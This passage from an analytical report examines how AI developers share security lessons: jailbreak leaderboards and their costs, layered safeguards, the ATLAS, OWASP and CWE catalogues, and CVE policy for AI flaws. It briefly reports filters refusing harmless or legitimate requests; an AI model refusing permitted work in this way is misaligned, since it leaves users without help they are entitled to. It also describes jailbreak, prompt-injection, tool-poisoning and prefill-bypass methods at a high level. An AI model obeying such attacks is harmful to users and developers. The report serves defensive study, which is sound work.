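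They applied the same method to the weaker models, adding the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable and discounting near-duplicates. A universal jailbreak for one domain costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. These ranges exclude biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak. By this measure, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are at least 70 to 140 times as expensive to break as Grok, depending on the domain. All these prices assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

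In its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI wrote that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every domain. This claim is overstated, given the result for biology.

The zeros also have limits, because FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance and left out methods that adjust to the model's replies, which are stronger but more expensive. Gleave thinks a determined expert could break Anthropic's and OpenAI's models within weeks. (A later section covers Amazon's report on Fable 5.) In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies said the UK government's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. For some models, though, the time it needed to find one had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

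Similar differences had appeared in November 2025 on HarmBench, a public test of whether models refuse harmful requests. GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 and Grok 4 scored 0.40, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025).

### A standard made of existing defences

Along with the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily found version of the collected jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can choose how to meet the standard, and Timm and colleagues argue that any leading developer could do so using defences that others have publicly described and already run in their products.

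They recommend several layers, so that one can catch what another misses. Filters check both the request and the answer, including encoded text and earlier messages in the conversation. Another monitor checks the model's reasoning, the working notes it writes before it answers. Gleave would choose this layer if he could have only one, because even a jailbroken model tends to write down what it is about to do. Probes check the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. Developers can also train the model to prioritize their instructions over the user's, so that a user can't simply switch the safeguards off.

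All of this was public in July 2026. Anthropic had described its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, in February 2025 and put them into use with Claude Opus 4 that May. OpenAI followed in July 2025 with layered defences for ChatGPT Agent. In the first section's terms, the lesson had been found, named and transmitted, but translation and repair were still missing at Google and SpaceXAI.

The best evidence for this comes from biology. When FAR.AI sent biological requests without any jailbreak, Google's system rejected at least 97% of them before they reached the model, and SpaceXAI's rejected more than 80%. Neither system rejected any explosives requests at that stage. Both companies evidently knew how to block requests but had chosen to do it thoroughly only in biology, or had only had time for that. SpaceXAI's improvement in biology was recent, as the expert found ten universal jailbreaks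 there against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3.

Defences other than blocking requests early can also work. OpenAI's system rejected fewer than 3% of the chemical requests before they reached GPT-5.6 Sol, which still withstood every chemical attack. An outsider can't tell which of the other layers was responsible, so a rival doesn't know exactly what to copy. Gleave suggests that companies could share the data they use to train refusals and their methods for generating it, which would help a rival much more than a general description.

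### Possible reasons for the gap

Google and SpaceXAI may simply have started later. Gleave says that safeguards take about a year of testing and adjustment before they are ready for a product, and that companies began with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues wrote in *STACK* (2025) that Google DeepMind and other developers had pledged to adopt layered defences soon, when Anthropic and OpenAI already had them. A later start would fit the results for biology well, but it becomes a weaker excuse with time, and FAR.AI ran its tests 14 months after Anthropic put its filters into use.

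Strong filters also block legitimate requests. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and switched him to a less capable model. A company can perhaps accept such mistakes in biology, but less easily in programming, which brings in much of the revenue and where malicious and legitimate code can look alike. Gleave also notes that after one of OpenAI's own test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI had to use an open model to investigate because the closed ones refused to help.

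FAR.AI's test can't show how often Anthropic's system blocks harmless requests, because the test used only harmful ones. The system rejected every request before it reached Fable 5, even without a jailbreak, but a system that rejected everything would have done just as well. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis therefore launched an index in December 2026 that also counts how often models answer harmless requests (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). A fair comparison of Fable 5 and Gemini would need to test both harmful and harmless requests.

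Each extra monitor also takes computing power, although probes need relatively little because they use activity the model produces anyway. But cost does not easily explain the biology results, because Google and SpaceXAI were already paying to screen biology requests. The stronger safeguards do not seem to come from more capable models either. According to Davies, capability explains only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks, and the improvements came from engineering work.

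Companies also disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. Gleave says FAR.AI reported what it considered a severe universal jailbreak to one developer and was told that fixing it was "not on our roadmap", while another developer gave the same kind of finding top priority. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the leaderboard was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He added that Google tests its models extensively and keeps improving its safeguards. Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a reporter's questions.

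Shah's point about severity is fair, but it doesn't fully account for the finding, because FAR.AI tested only weapons and cyberattacks and counted only attacks that worked on most requests in a domain. But it didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so some may have been less useful to an attacker than they looked. Differences in priorities and timing seem to explain the gap best, with false refusals a further obstacle in chemistry and programming.

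Even a company that fixes a problem can lose the fix in its next model. FAR.AI developed a test of whether models would try to persuade people of extreme positions, such as support for radicalisation. After it disclosed the results in 2025, OpenAI and Google made fixes that improved GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) then tested the next generation in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. The GPT and Claude models tried to persuade less than 10% of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without any jailbreak. Comparing it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found that the earlier improvement was gone.

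### Measurements since July

OpenAI and Google have both released new models since FAR.AI's test. In November 2026 tests listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, individual jailbreak attempts seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%.

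Even at these low rates, an attacker who keeps trying has a good chance of success. If attempts were independent, 20 of them in the chemical test would produce at least one success about 25% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 69% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. These figures suggest that this Google model is still easier to break than OpenAI's, but they don't show whether Google has closed the gap that FAR.AI measured, because one success is much less than a universal jailbreak.

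Attack success rates vary more widely across the industry. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% of attempts against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Rankings also depend on the kind of attack. On the jailbreak tests in *aiXamine* (2026), which covers somewhat older models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 99 out of 100, slightly ahead of Claude 4.5. But inside Qoder, Xu and colleagues broke Qwen models, among others, almost every time. Gemini 3 scored about 95 in *aiXamine* against two sets of fixed attacks, but 20 against one that adapts to the model's replies. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared 15 models and likewise found that resistance to a single message doesn't predict resistance over a longer conversation. A developer that adopts a rival's defence because it did well on one test may still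 be vulnerable to other attacks.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst in an independent tracker of how models behave as agents, Whitehead (2026) reported in December in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A developer can put filters around a model it hosts, but someone who downloads the model can run it without them. The remaining safeguard is the model's trained refusals, which are often easy to get around. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they began each of its answers with the same short text, it complied with up to 99.4%.

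Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model. He expects that if every US developer adopted the best safeguards now in use, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. To make these models safer, he favors removing dangerous material from the training data, as OpenAI did for its open model gpt-oss. Few developers have copied this, and he thinks they are reluctant to alter the most expensive stage of training.

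## The shared catalogues: MITRE ATLAS, OWASP and CWE

Engineers can look up the kinds of flaws other AI products have had in three free public catalogues: MITRE's ATLAS, the OWASP lists and MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE).

### ATLAS: what attackers do

MITRE and Microsoft started a catalogue of attacks on machine learning in 2020, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, and MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS the next year. Its layout follows ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. It has four main kinds of entry:

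- A tactic is a goal that an attacker has at some stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data.
- A technique is a way of reaching that goal. Some techniques have sub-techniques.
- A mitigation is a defence, such as limiting which tools an AI agent may use.
- A case study describes one attack step by step and names the target and the attacker, if known.

CyberDefenders says that every ATLAS technique rests on published research or a documented incident. Since September 2025, MITRE has also given each technique one of three labels for the strength of that evidence. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" means testers have used it successfully on a realistic system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

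Many of the case studies describe tests. In the July data release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), 11 of the first 15 cover exercises in which researchers or a company's own staff attacked a system to see whether it could be done.

ATLAS has grown quickly since 2025. The table's launch figures come from MITRE (2021), its September 2025 figures from MITRE's update notes, and its later counts from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* and EC-Council, a training organisation.

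| Date | Techniques, including sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 47 | None | 13 |
| September 2025 | 112 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 140 | 32 | 42 |
| Mid-2026 | 170 | 35 | 57 |

The July 2026 release has 37 mitigations and 16 tactics.

Much of ATLAS's recent growth concerns AI agents. In September 2025, MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques developed with the security firm Zenity. In one, the attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory to affect later conversations. In another, the attacker changes an agent's configuration file, for example to switch off a security setting. In July 2026, MITRE divided "tool poisoning" into three sub-techniques, depending on whether the attacker tampers with a tool's description, its code or the output it returns. A poisoned email tool might send each message correctly while secretly copying it to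 the attacker.

MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, and anyone can propose an entry. Many of the additions came from a project at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded research group. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 companies for contributing to the project in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. Most are banks, security firms and other large businesses that use AI, and Microsoft is the only one that belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. The project therefore probably drew more on the experience of companies defending AI systems than on the experience of leading developers.

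MITRE also investigates some new threats separately. In February 2026, it examined incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight (MITRE, 2026). It matched the incidents to ATLAS techniques and identified the techniques that attackers depended on most. These findings should be useful to a company building a different agent, because blocking a technique that many attacks need can stop several of them at once.

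### The OWASP lists: which risks matter most

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models. It has had three editions, in 2023, November 2024 (the "2025" edition) and August 2026. Each entry explains a risk, gives example attacks and suggests defences. OWASP (2026) says hundreds of experts contributed to the latest edition.

Until 2026, the ranking depended entirely on practitioners' judgement. For the new edition, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of them had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

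| Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model obeys instructions it should treat as data | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private data | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | A model, dataset or library from outside is unsafe | 3 | 4 |
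| Data and model poisoning | An attacker tampers with training data or the model | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Cheap requests trigger expensive computation | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | A wrong answer leads to a bad decision or action | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | An attacker extracts hidden instructions or other background material | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The searchable store that feeds the model is insecure | 8 | 9 |
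| Improper output handling | The application trusts what the model writes | 5 | 10 |

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

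The data can't establish that. Earlier cases showed that a company can repair a hosted chatbot without leaving any public record, so attacks may be missing because nobody reported them. Prompt injection could also look rarer than it is if the classifiers filed attacks by their outcome. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, started with prompt injection and ended with stolen data. OWASP was probably right to give the incidents only a quarter of the weight.

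In December 2025 the project published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Invicti explains that the LLM list is for products in which the model is one component, while the agent list is for models that use tools, remember things between sessions and take actions with lasting effects. AI code editors like those Marzouk tested need both lists. The 2026 LLM edition refers readers to the agent list at the entries where the two overlap most, such as excessive agency.

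The project has commercial sponsors, including the security companies F5 and WitnessAI. Wilson is an executive at the security firm Exabeam, and Zenity, which helped MITRE write its agent techniques, publicly supports the OWASP list. Firms that sell protection for agents benefit when agent risks rank high, but the incident records also supported moving excessive agency up, so the vendors' influence alone doesn't explain its new position.

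### CWE: the mistake behind the flaw

Two CWE entries matter most for the image leak: CWE-1427, on prompt injection, and CWE-1426, on unchecked output from a generative model.

An outsider, Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian, submitted CWE-1427 in June 2024. CWE's AI working group commented on it over several meetings, and MITRE published it that November. MITRE has since revised it, most recently adding examples in December 2025.

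The entry is more practical than most ATLAS techniques. It lists the stages of development at which the mistake can arise, possible defences, ways to detect the problem and a few real vulnerabilities. It also includes sample code before and after a repair. In one sample, a program uses a chatbot to compare two numbered catalogue entries, and an attacker adds an instruction after one of the numbers. The repaired program accepts only correctly formatted numbers. This works because valid input has a fixed format. A chatbot that summarises web pages can't use the same repair, because almost any text could be valid.

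The second sample is less convincing. An agent's hidden instructions contain a secret token, and the repair is to add an instruction never to reveal it. MITRE's entry describes the risk of prompt injection as "significantly mitigated" after this change, but Rehberger easily got around hidden instructions of this kind in Google's Colab AI. The entry also suggests a better repair, keeping the secret out of the instructions.

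It also rates cleaning untrusted input as highly effective. That is often true for database commands, where programmers can look for characters with a special meaning. But a malicious instruction to a language model can be an ordinary sentence, as in the EchoLeak email.

### Filing the image leak

An engineer building a new chatbot might want to use the catalogues to learn from the leak in which planted text made Bing Chat send out private data through an image.

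| Catalogue | Where the leak belongs | What the engineer learns | What the engineer still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then LLM Response Rendering | How the data gets from the conversation to the attacker | A specific repair, and a list of affected products |
| OWASP | Mainly prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling | That loading outside content automatically can leak data, and what general defences exist | A record of which products had the leak and whether their repairs held |
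| CWE | CWE-1426 for the output, possibly CWE-1427 for the input | Which check was missing, and general ways to look for the mistake | A test for this leak and the details of earlier repairs |

ATLAS explains the leak itself most clearly. Its LLM Response Rendering entry describes how a chat interface turns the model's text into an image request, and notes that attackers can use HTML as well as Markdown. MITRE labels the technique "Demonstrated", so anyone who filters the catalogue for attacks used in real incidents won't see it.

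The technique entry cites no references and names no products. A separate case study covers the leak in ChatGPT. The copy of that case study on PromptRiskDB, a third-party site, shows each step and adds that the planted text could also make ChatGPT use a travel plugin the user hadn't asked for. An engineer who reads only the technique entry would miss these details.

Repairs are harder to find. In May 2026, PromptRiskDB linked no defence to the image technique. Some ATLAS mitigations could help, such as checking a model's output, but the 37 in the July release don't include restricting where images may load from, as Microsoft did for Bing Chat.

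The leak relates to at least three entries in OWASP's list. The closest match is improper output handling, which since August 2026 has explicitly covered chat interfaces that automatically fetch outside content mentioned in a model's reply. The entry fell from fifth place to tenth at the same time. It had been second in the 2023 edition, under the name "insecure output handling". An engineer with time for only the top five risks would now skip the entry that describes the leak most directly, although Invicti attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent.

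CWE-1426 fits the way Bing Chat handled the reply. The planted text is harder to classify, because MITRE warns in its notes on CWE-1427 that a different entry may be needed when the instructions come from an outside source that the product should not have trusted, as they did in Bing Chat. In practice, people do file such cases under CWE-1427. One vulnerability record under that entry describes a GitLab flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract a private issue. Unlike the CWE entry, the record lists the affected GitLab versions.

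The engineer could still lose data after blocking images from unknown domains, because EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got data out through domains that Microsoft had approved. A useful warning to a rival would include such failures, but the engineer has to read the researchers' own accounts to learn about them.

Testing advice is similarly general. CWE-1427 recommends trying known prompt injection attacks and adapting them to the product. In July 2026, MITRE added an ATLAS mitigation on red teams, the people a company authorises to attack its systems. The mitigation advises companies to turn each confirmed failure into a test they can rerun after later changes. Such a test might have caught the image leak that Rehberger found in Google AI Studio after an earlier fix.

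MITRE is also working on attacks that defenders can run themselves. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) set out a plan to produce reproducible vulnerability reports with the groups that handle AI for CWE and CVE. By May 2026, according to Cunningham and Dotter, the Center had written scripts that simulate prompt injection against a company's chatbot and planned to release them publicly. Engineers at rival firms could run those scripts on their own products, which would help them more than another description of prompt injection.

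### How well the catalogues spread a lesson

A shared name is useful when companies don't share code or internal reports. The software consultancy Thoughtworks says in its *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a common vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. A common name also lets an engineer tell whether two researchers are describing the same attack. The 2026 OWASP edition has an appendix that matches its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and CWE.

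The connections are still incomplete, even within MITRE. Its D3FEND catalogue is meant to connect attacks with defences, but the page for the image technique links to no components to defend and invites contributions. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* links CWE-1427 to no attack or defence. An engineer therefore can't follow the references all the way from the attack to its repair.

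The categories are also broad. ATLAS has a single entry for jailbreaks, with no subdivisions, whereas FAR.AI collected 67 techniques for its test of four companies' models. A developer can't learn from a single entry which mechanisms to defend against, though a catalogue that listed every variant would be hard to maintain because jailbreaks change quickly.

Developers can use a catalogue as a checklist of defences to add, but it can't show whether those defences work. ATLAS's entry on guardrails covers eight kinds of check, from screening prompts to validating the format of answers. Microsoft 365 Copilot would have looked well protected on a checklist when EchoLeak got past its safeguards.

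New entries can take a long time to appear. MITRE published CWE-1427 nineteen months after Rehberger reported the Bing Chat leak, and created the ATLAS technique for the image leak in April 2025, two years after his report. Some delay is unavoidable if a catalogue requires evidence, but the monthly updates should shorten it. ATLAS isn't always late. It added its technique for changing an agent's configuration in September 2025, more than two months before Marzouk published his attacks on code editors, several of which relied on changing settings.

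Faster publication wouldn't necessarily have prevented the later image leaks. The ATLAS technique had been available for more than seven months when PromptArmor reported the leak in HuggingChat.

It is hard to tell how often developers act on the catalogues. The 2026 OWASP list was downloaded more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, which shows interest but not whether anyone changed a product. In early August 2026, only 19 vulnerability records cited MITRE's entry for CWE-1427. Marzouk's research alone had produced 24 CVE numbers by December 2025, and his attacks began with prompt injection, so at least five of those 24 must have been filed under other weaknesses or none. Someone searching CWE-1427 for examples would miss them. Better evidence would be a study of whether products are less likely to have a flaw after it enters a catalogue, but no such study seems to exist.

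ATLAS also contains advice that could discourage sharing. Its first mitigation is to limit what a company publishes about the technology in its AI products, because attackers can use those details. ATLAS also lists searching published research on AI vulnerabilities as an attack technique. The concern is reasonable, since an attacker can read a public catalogue as easily as a rival's engineer can. But a company that followed the advice strictly might also withhold the details of its repairs.

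The maintainers present the catalogues as guidance, so it would be unfair to judge them as regulators. OWASP (2026) describes its list as a guide for developers, security teams and executives, and Scott Clinton, who chairs the project, speaks of "open, practical guidance" that they can use in their work. CyberDefenders similarly says that ATLAS describes what attackers do and doesn't tell companies which protections to buy. Because the catalogues are voluntary, volunteers can publish a new risk without first getting every affected company to agree, but developers can also read about a flaw and leave it in place.

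In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard is meant to extend OWASP's advice to controls that operate while an agent is running. If developers adopt it, those controls could stop some harmful actions even when the model has been manipulated, but adoption is also voluntary.

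## Which AI flaws get a CVE number

Unlike the public catalogues, which describe types of flaw, a CVE record identifies a specific product that had a flaw, usually with the affected versions. A developer could therefore use these records to see what has gone wrong in its rivals' products. But many AI flaws never get a number, and companies whose products share a flaw often disagree about whether it should get one.

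### How a flaw gets its number

MITRE runs the CVE Program, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it. The program authorises other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to assign the numbers. There were 502 CNAs by the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Many are software companies that number the flaws in their own products.

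Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an AI code editor that can leak a user's files. If the editor's maker is a CNA, it gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. The maker decides whether the flaw meets the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. If it does, and the flaw is public or will become public, the maker should assign a number under the program's rules.

The maker can also refuse to assign a number. If the flaw is public and the maker declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether it is a vulnerability. If the Root decides it is, another CNA assigns the number. If the flaw is still private and the maker says there is no vulnerability, the researcher must go through a dispute process. A researcher facing an unwilling company is therefore in a stronger position to get a number after publishing.

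Each CVE record must name at least one affected product, describe the flaw, state its type or cause, and link to a public account of it. It should also list the fixed versions and classify the flaw with a CWE entry. The rules don't require it to explain how the fix works, which is what a rival developer would most want to know.

Customers use the CVE number to connect information from different places. With ordinary software, a scanner compares the programs installed on a company's computers with the products in the records and reports any match, and the company looks up the patch under the same number. The security firm Zafran argues that without such identifiers for AI problems, it takes longer to get from discovery to fix. At a forum held in July by the CVE Program (2026), Ray Carney of Tenable, which makes scanners, said that customers can learn from a record that a vulnerability exists,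 but not whether to fix it first. To decide that, they need to know, for example, whether attackers are using the vulnerability and whether attackers can reach the affected system.

Scanners are little help with a hosted chatbot because the customer hasn't installed anything. The CVE program has a tag for records that cover only hosted services. Customers can do little with such a record, but a rival's engineers could still learn from it.

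### Models or applications

Since 2024, CNAs may not accept or refuse a flaw solely because it involves AI or a cloud service. Notes from a workshop that the CVE Program (2024) held that October overstate the change by summarising it as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!", because a CNA still has to decide whether an AI model's bad behaviour is a vulnerability.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that AI models usually shouldn't get CVE numbers. It compares attacks on models with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a website's search box. The database executes the commands as designed, and the fault lies with the website that passed them on. In NVIDIA's view, a model that responds to a hostile prompt is also working as designed, so any CVE number should go to the application that failed to control who could query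 the model or to check its output.

NVIDIA also has a practical reason, which is that a CVE number should help users find and fix a specific problem. A number for "this model is open to hostile prompts" wouldn't identify one, because that is true of every model.

The image leaks and ShadowMQ mostly fit this view, because their fixes belong in the interface and the software that serves the models. The program's AI Working Group, formed in August 2024, leans the same way. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October, the group had drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get numbers, and it emphasised that most issues arise in applications, not in the models. Board members wanted the guidance to distinguish more precisely between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits.

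NVIDIA's argument works less well for jailbreaks. FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5, so a particular jailbreak can be specific to certain products even if all models are open to attack in principle. For a hosted model, NVIDIA could reply that the difference comes from the surrounding filters, which belong to the application. That reply doesn't apply to an open-weight model that someone runs without filters. Its refusals come from its weights, and the developer can improve them only by training and releasing a new version, which closely resembles a patch.

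Most jailbreaks are a poor fit for CVE records. A CVE record should list the version that fixed the problem, but a developer can rarely show that a jailbreak has completely stopped working. The program's rules also discourage assigning numbers to bypasses of a defence known to be imperfect, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw. In EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, wording an email to evade a classifier would probably not qualify by itself. The link filter's failure to catch one form of Markdown probably would, because it was a specific error that could be fixed.

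The security company Palo Alto Networks thinks the CVE program's scope is too narrow. Its paper *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) points to poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, in which an attacker crafts inputs that the model misjudges. The company says the program has concentrated on vulnerabilities and leaves out harmful objects such as poisoned datasets and backdoored models. It wants a way to catalogue these objects, preferably within the existing system because so many organisations already use it.

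The two companies disagree less about backdoored models than they seem to. NVIDIA accepts that a deliberately poisoned model might deserve a CVE number, because the poisoned weights are a particular file that users can identify and remove. The CVE program's rules also allow, but don't require, a number for a product that someone has modified to be malicious, so a tampered copy of a legitimate model could qualify. It is less clear that a dataset would count as a product.

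They differ most on evasion. One of NVIDIA's examples is an image of a stop sign, altered too slightly for a person to notice, that a model reads as a speed limit sign. NVIDIA says the application should have detected or limited such inputs. That is reasonable advice, but when no application can do this reliably, there is no fixed version to list in a CVE record, and a developer whose model makes the same error won't learn of it through CVE.

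*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) outlines a separate AI vulnerability database, with its own severity scores and classes of weakness, that would also record problems such as biased training data. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* instead proposes the smallest changes that would let the CVE process handle machine-learning flaws, and describes the idea as largely untested. A separate database could accept more kinds of flaw, but developers would have to start checking it.

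### What the companies' own policies cover

Because a software maker usually gets the first say, its own policy matters as much as the program's definition. OpenAI is a CNA, and the policy that OpenAI (2025) published that November is unusually explicit:

- It covers security flaws that people outside OpenAI's normal internal security processes discover.
- OpenAI will generally assign numbers to flaws in software it distributes, including those that users must act to fix.
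- It will generally not assign them to flaws on its own servers.
- It will not assign them to misconfigurations, or to changes that merely add another layer of defence.
- Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour are out of scope, and OpenAI asks people to report them through other channels.

OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI runs on the user's computer. It had a flaw that let a malicious project run commands there, and that flaw received a CVE number. Under this policy, an image leak in the web version of ChatGPT probably wouldn't get one, because OpenAI could fix it without any action from users. The same leak in the iPhone app might get one, because OpenAI distributes the app.

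The exclusion of server flaws is hard to reconcile with the program's rules, which forbid a CNA to decide whether to assign a number solely because a product is a cloud service. OpenAI could answer that its test is whether users need to act, but the rules also recommend a number for any flaw that could cause significant harm, even if users don't need to act. The word "generally" lets OpenAI follow that recommendation, and a Root can still intervene once a flaw is public.

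Limiting CVE numbers to flaws that outsiders find probably matters more for sharing. If OpenAI's own staff find and fix a flaw, its policy doesn't provide for a number. The CVE program doesn't require one either, because CNAs mustn't number flaws that nobody intends to disclose. Rivals also have no researcher's blog post to read, as they can when an outsider finds the flaw.

*Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reported that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays researchers for finding flaws, has exclusions similar to those in OpenAI's policy. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which researchers can report to a separate address. These exclusions limit what Anthropic pays for, but they don't determine which flaws get CVE numbers. Radical Notion's *Anthropic Vulnerabilities*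 counted 39 CVE numbers for Anthropic's products by late August 2026, including one for a flaw that attackers had exploited.

Microsoft is more open than OpenAI about flaws on its servers. Since 2024 it has promised CVE numbers for critical cloud vulnerabilities even when customers don't need to act. EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed on its own servers, has an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, while OpenAI's policy would generally leave out a similar flaw. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* still quotes an older CVE definition, "a weakness in the computational logic (e.g., code)". A strict reading would exclude anything a model has learned to do. But EchoLeak began with a model following instructions planted in text, so Microsoft evidently reads the definition more loosely, at least when the result is stolen data.

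Google's approach is less clear and has to be inferred from individual cases. Google called the image leak in its Antigravity editor "intended behavior". A company that describes a leak as intended is unlikely to assign it a CVE number, although a Root doesn't have to accept that description.

Smaller companies often have no policy on AI flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Companies that build models were the most likely to mention them, while many that build applications on top of those models had generic policies. If most of the fixable flaws are in applications, as NVIDIA and the CVE working group believe, the companies with most of those flaws tend to have less clear policies.

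### The same flaw, with and without a number

IDEsaster, Marzouk's set of attacks that misuse ordinary features of AI code editors, shows how unevenly companies apply the criteria for CVE numbers. The Hacker News lists the outcome by product for three of the attacks. A dash means The Hacker News doesn't list the product for that attack.

| Product | Leaking data through a file's format description | Running a program through editor settings | Running a program through workspace settings |
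|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | CVE-2025-49150 | CVE-2025-54130 | CVE-2025-61590 |
| Roo Code | CVE-2025-53097 | CVE-2025-53536 | CVE-2025-58372 |
| GitHub Copilot | No number | CVE-2025-53773 | CVE-2025-64660 |
| JetBrains Junie | CVE-2025-58335 | – | – |
| Zed.dev | – | CVE-2025-55012 | – |
| Kiro.dev | No number | – | – |
| Claude Code | Security warning only | Security warning only | – |

A search of the CVE list for the data leak would find three of the six affected products: Cursor, Roo Code and JetBrains Junie. GitHub Copilot has numbers for the two attacks that run a program but none for the leak. Severity may be the reason, since running a program on someone's computer is usually worse than reading a file, but those three products have numbers for the leak too.

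Anthropic's choice to issue a warning for Claude Code has some basis in the CVE program's rules. CNAs may decide that a well-documented, widely known default setting is not a vulnerability, and a developer who opens a stranger's project takes a risk. Under the same rules, a default that directly enables an attack should count as a vulnerability. The attacks that run a program depend on the agent changing project files without approval, which the editors allowed by default. Both readings are defensible, so rivals whose products share a flaw can reach different decisions without breaking a rule.

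A warning tells users who read it about the danger, but it gives scanners nothing to match, and a rival's engineer won't find it when searching the CVE list for flaws like their own.

### How many CVE records concern AI

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) analysed about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. A group of AI agents sorted the records into three categories: records unrelated to AI, ordinary flaws in software that AI products depend on, and attacks aimed at the AI itself. One part of the system proposed a category and another criticised the choice. The system then matched the attacks on AI to a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

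About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Two-thirds of these (1.05% of all records) were ordinary flaws in supporting software. The remaining 0.52%, about 670 records, involved attacks on the AI itself. These records became more common from 2024, but some types of attack in NIST's taxonomy were still rare.

The CVE list contains the flaws that CNAs decided to number, and many CNAs exclude model behaviour. The low count for attacks on AI could reflect those decisions as much as the flaws themselves, so it is not clear support for NVIDIA's view that the real flaws are in the surrounding software. Maugeri also recommends that future work use the full advisories and other sources beyond the records, since a brief description may not reveal that an AI component was involved.

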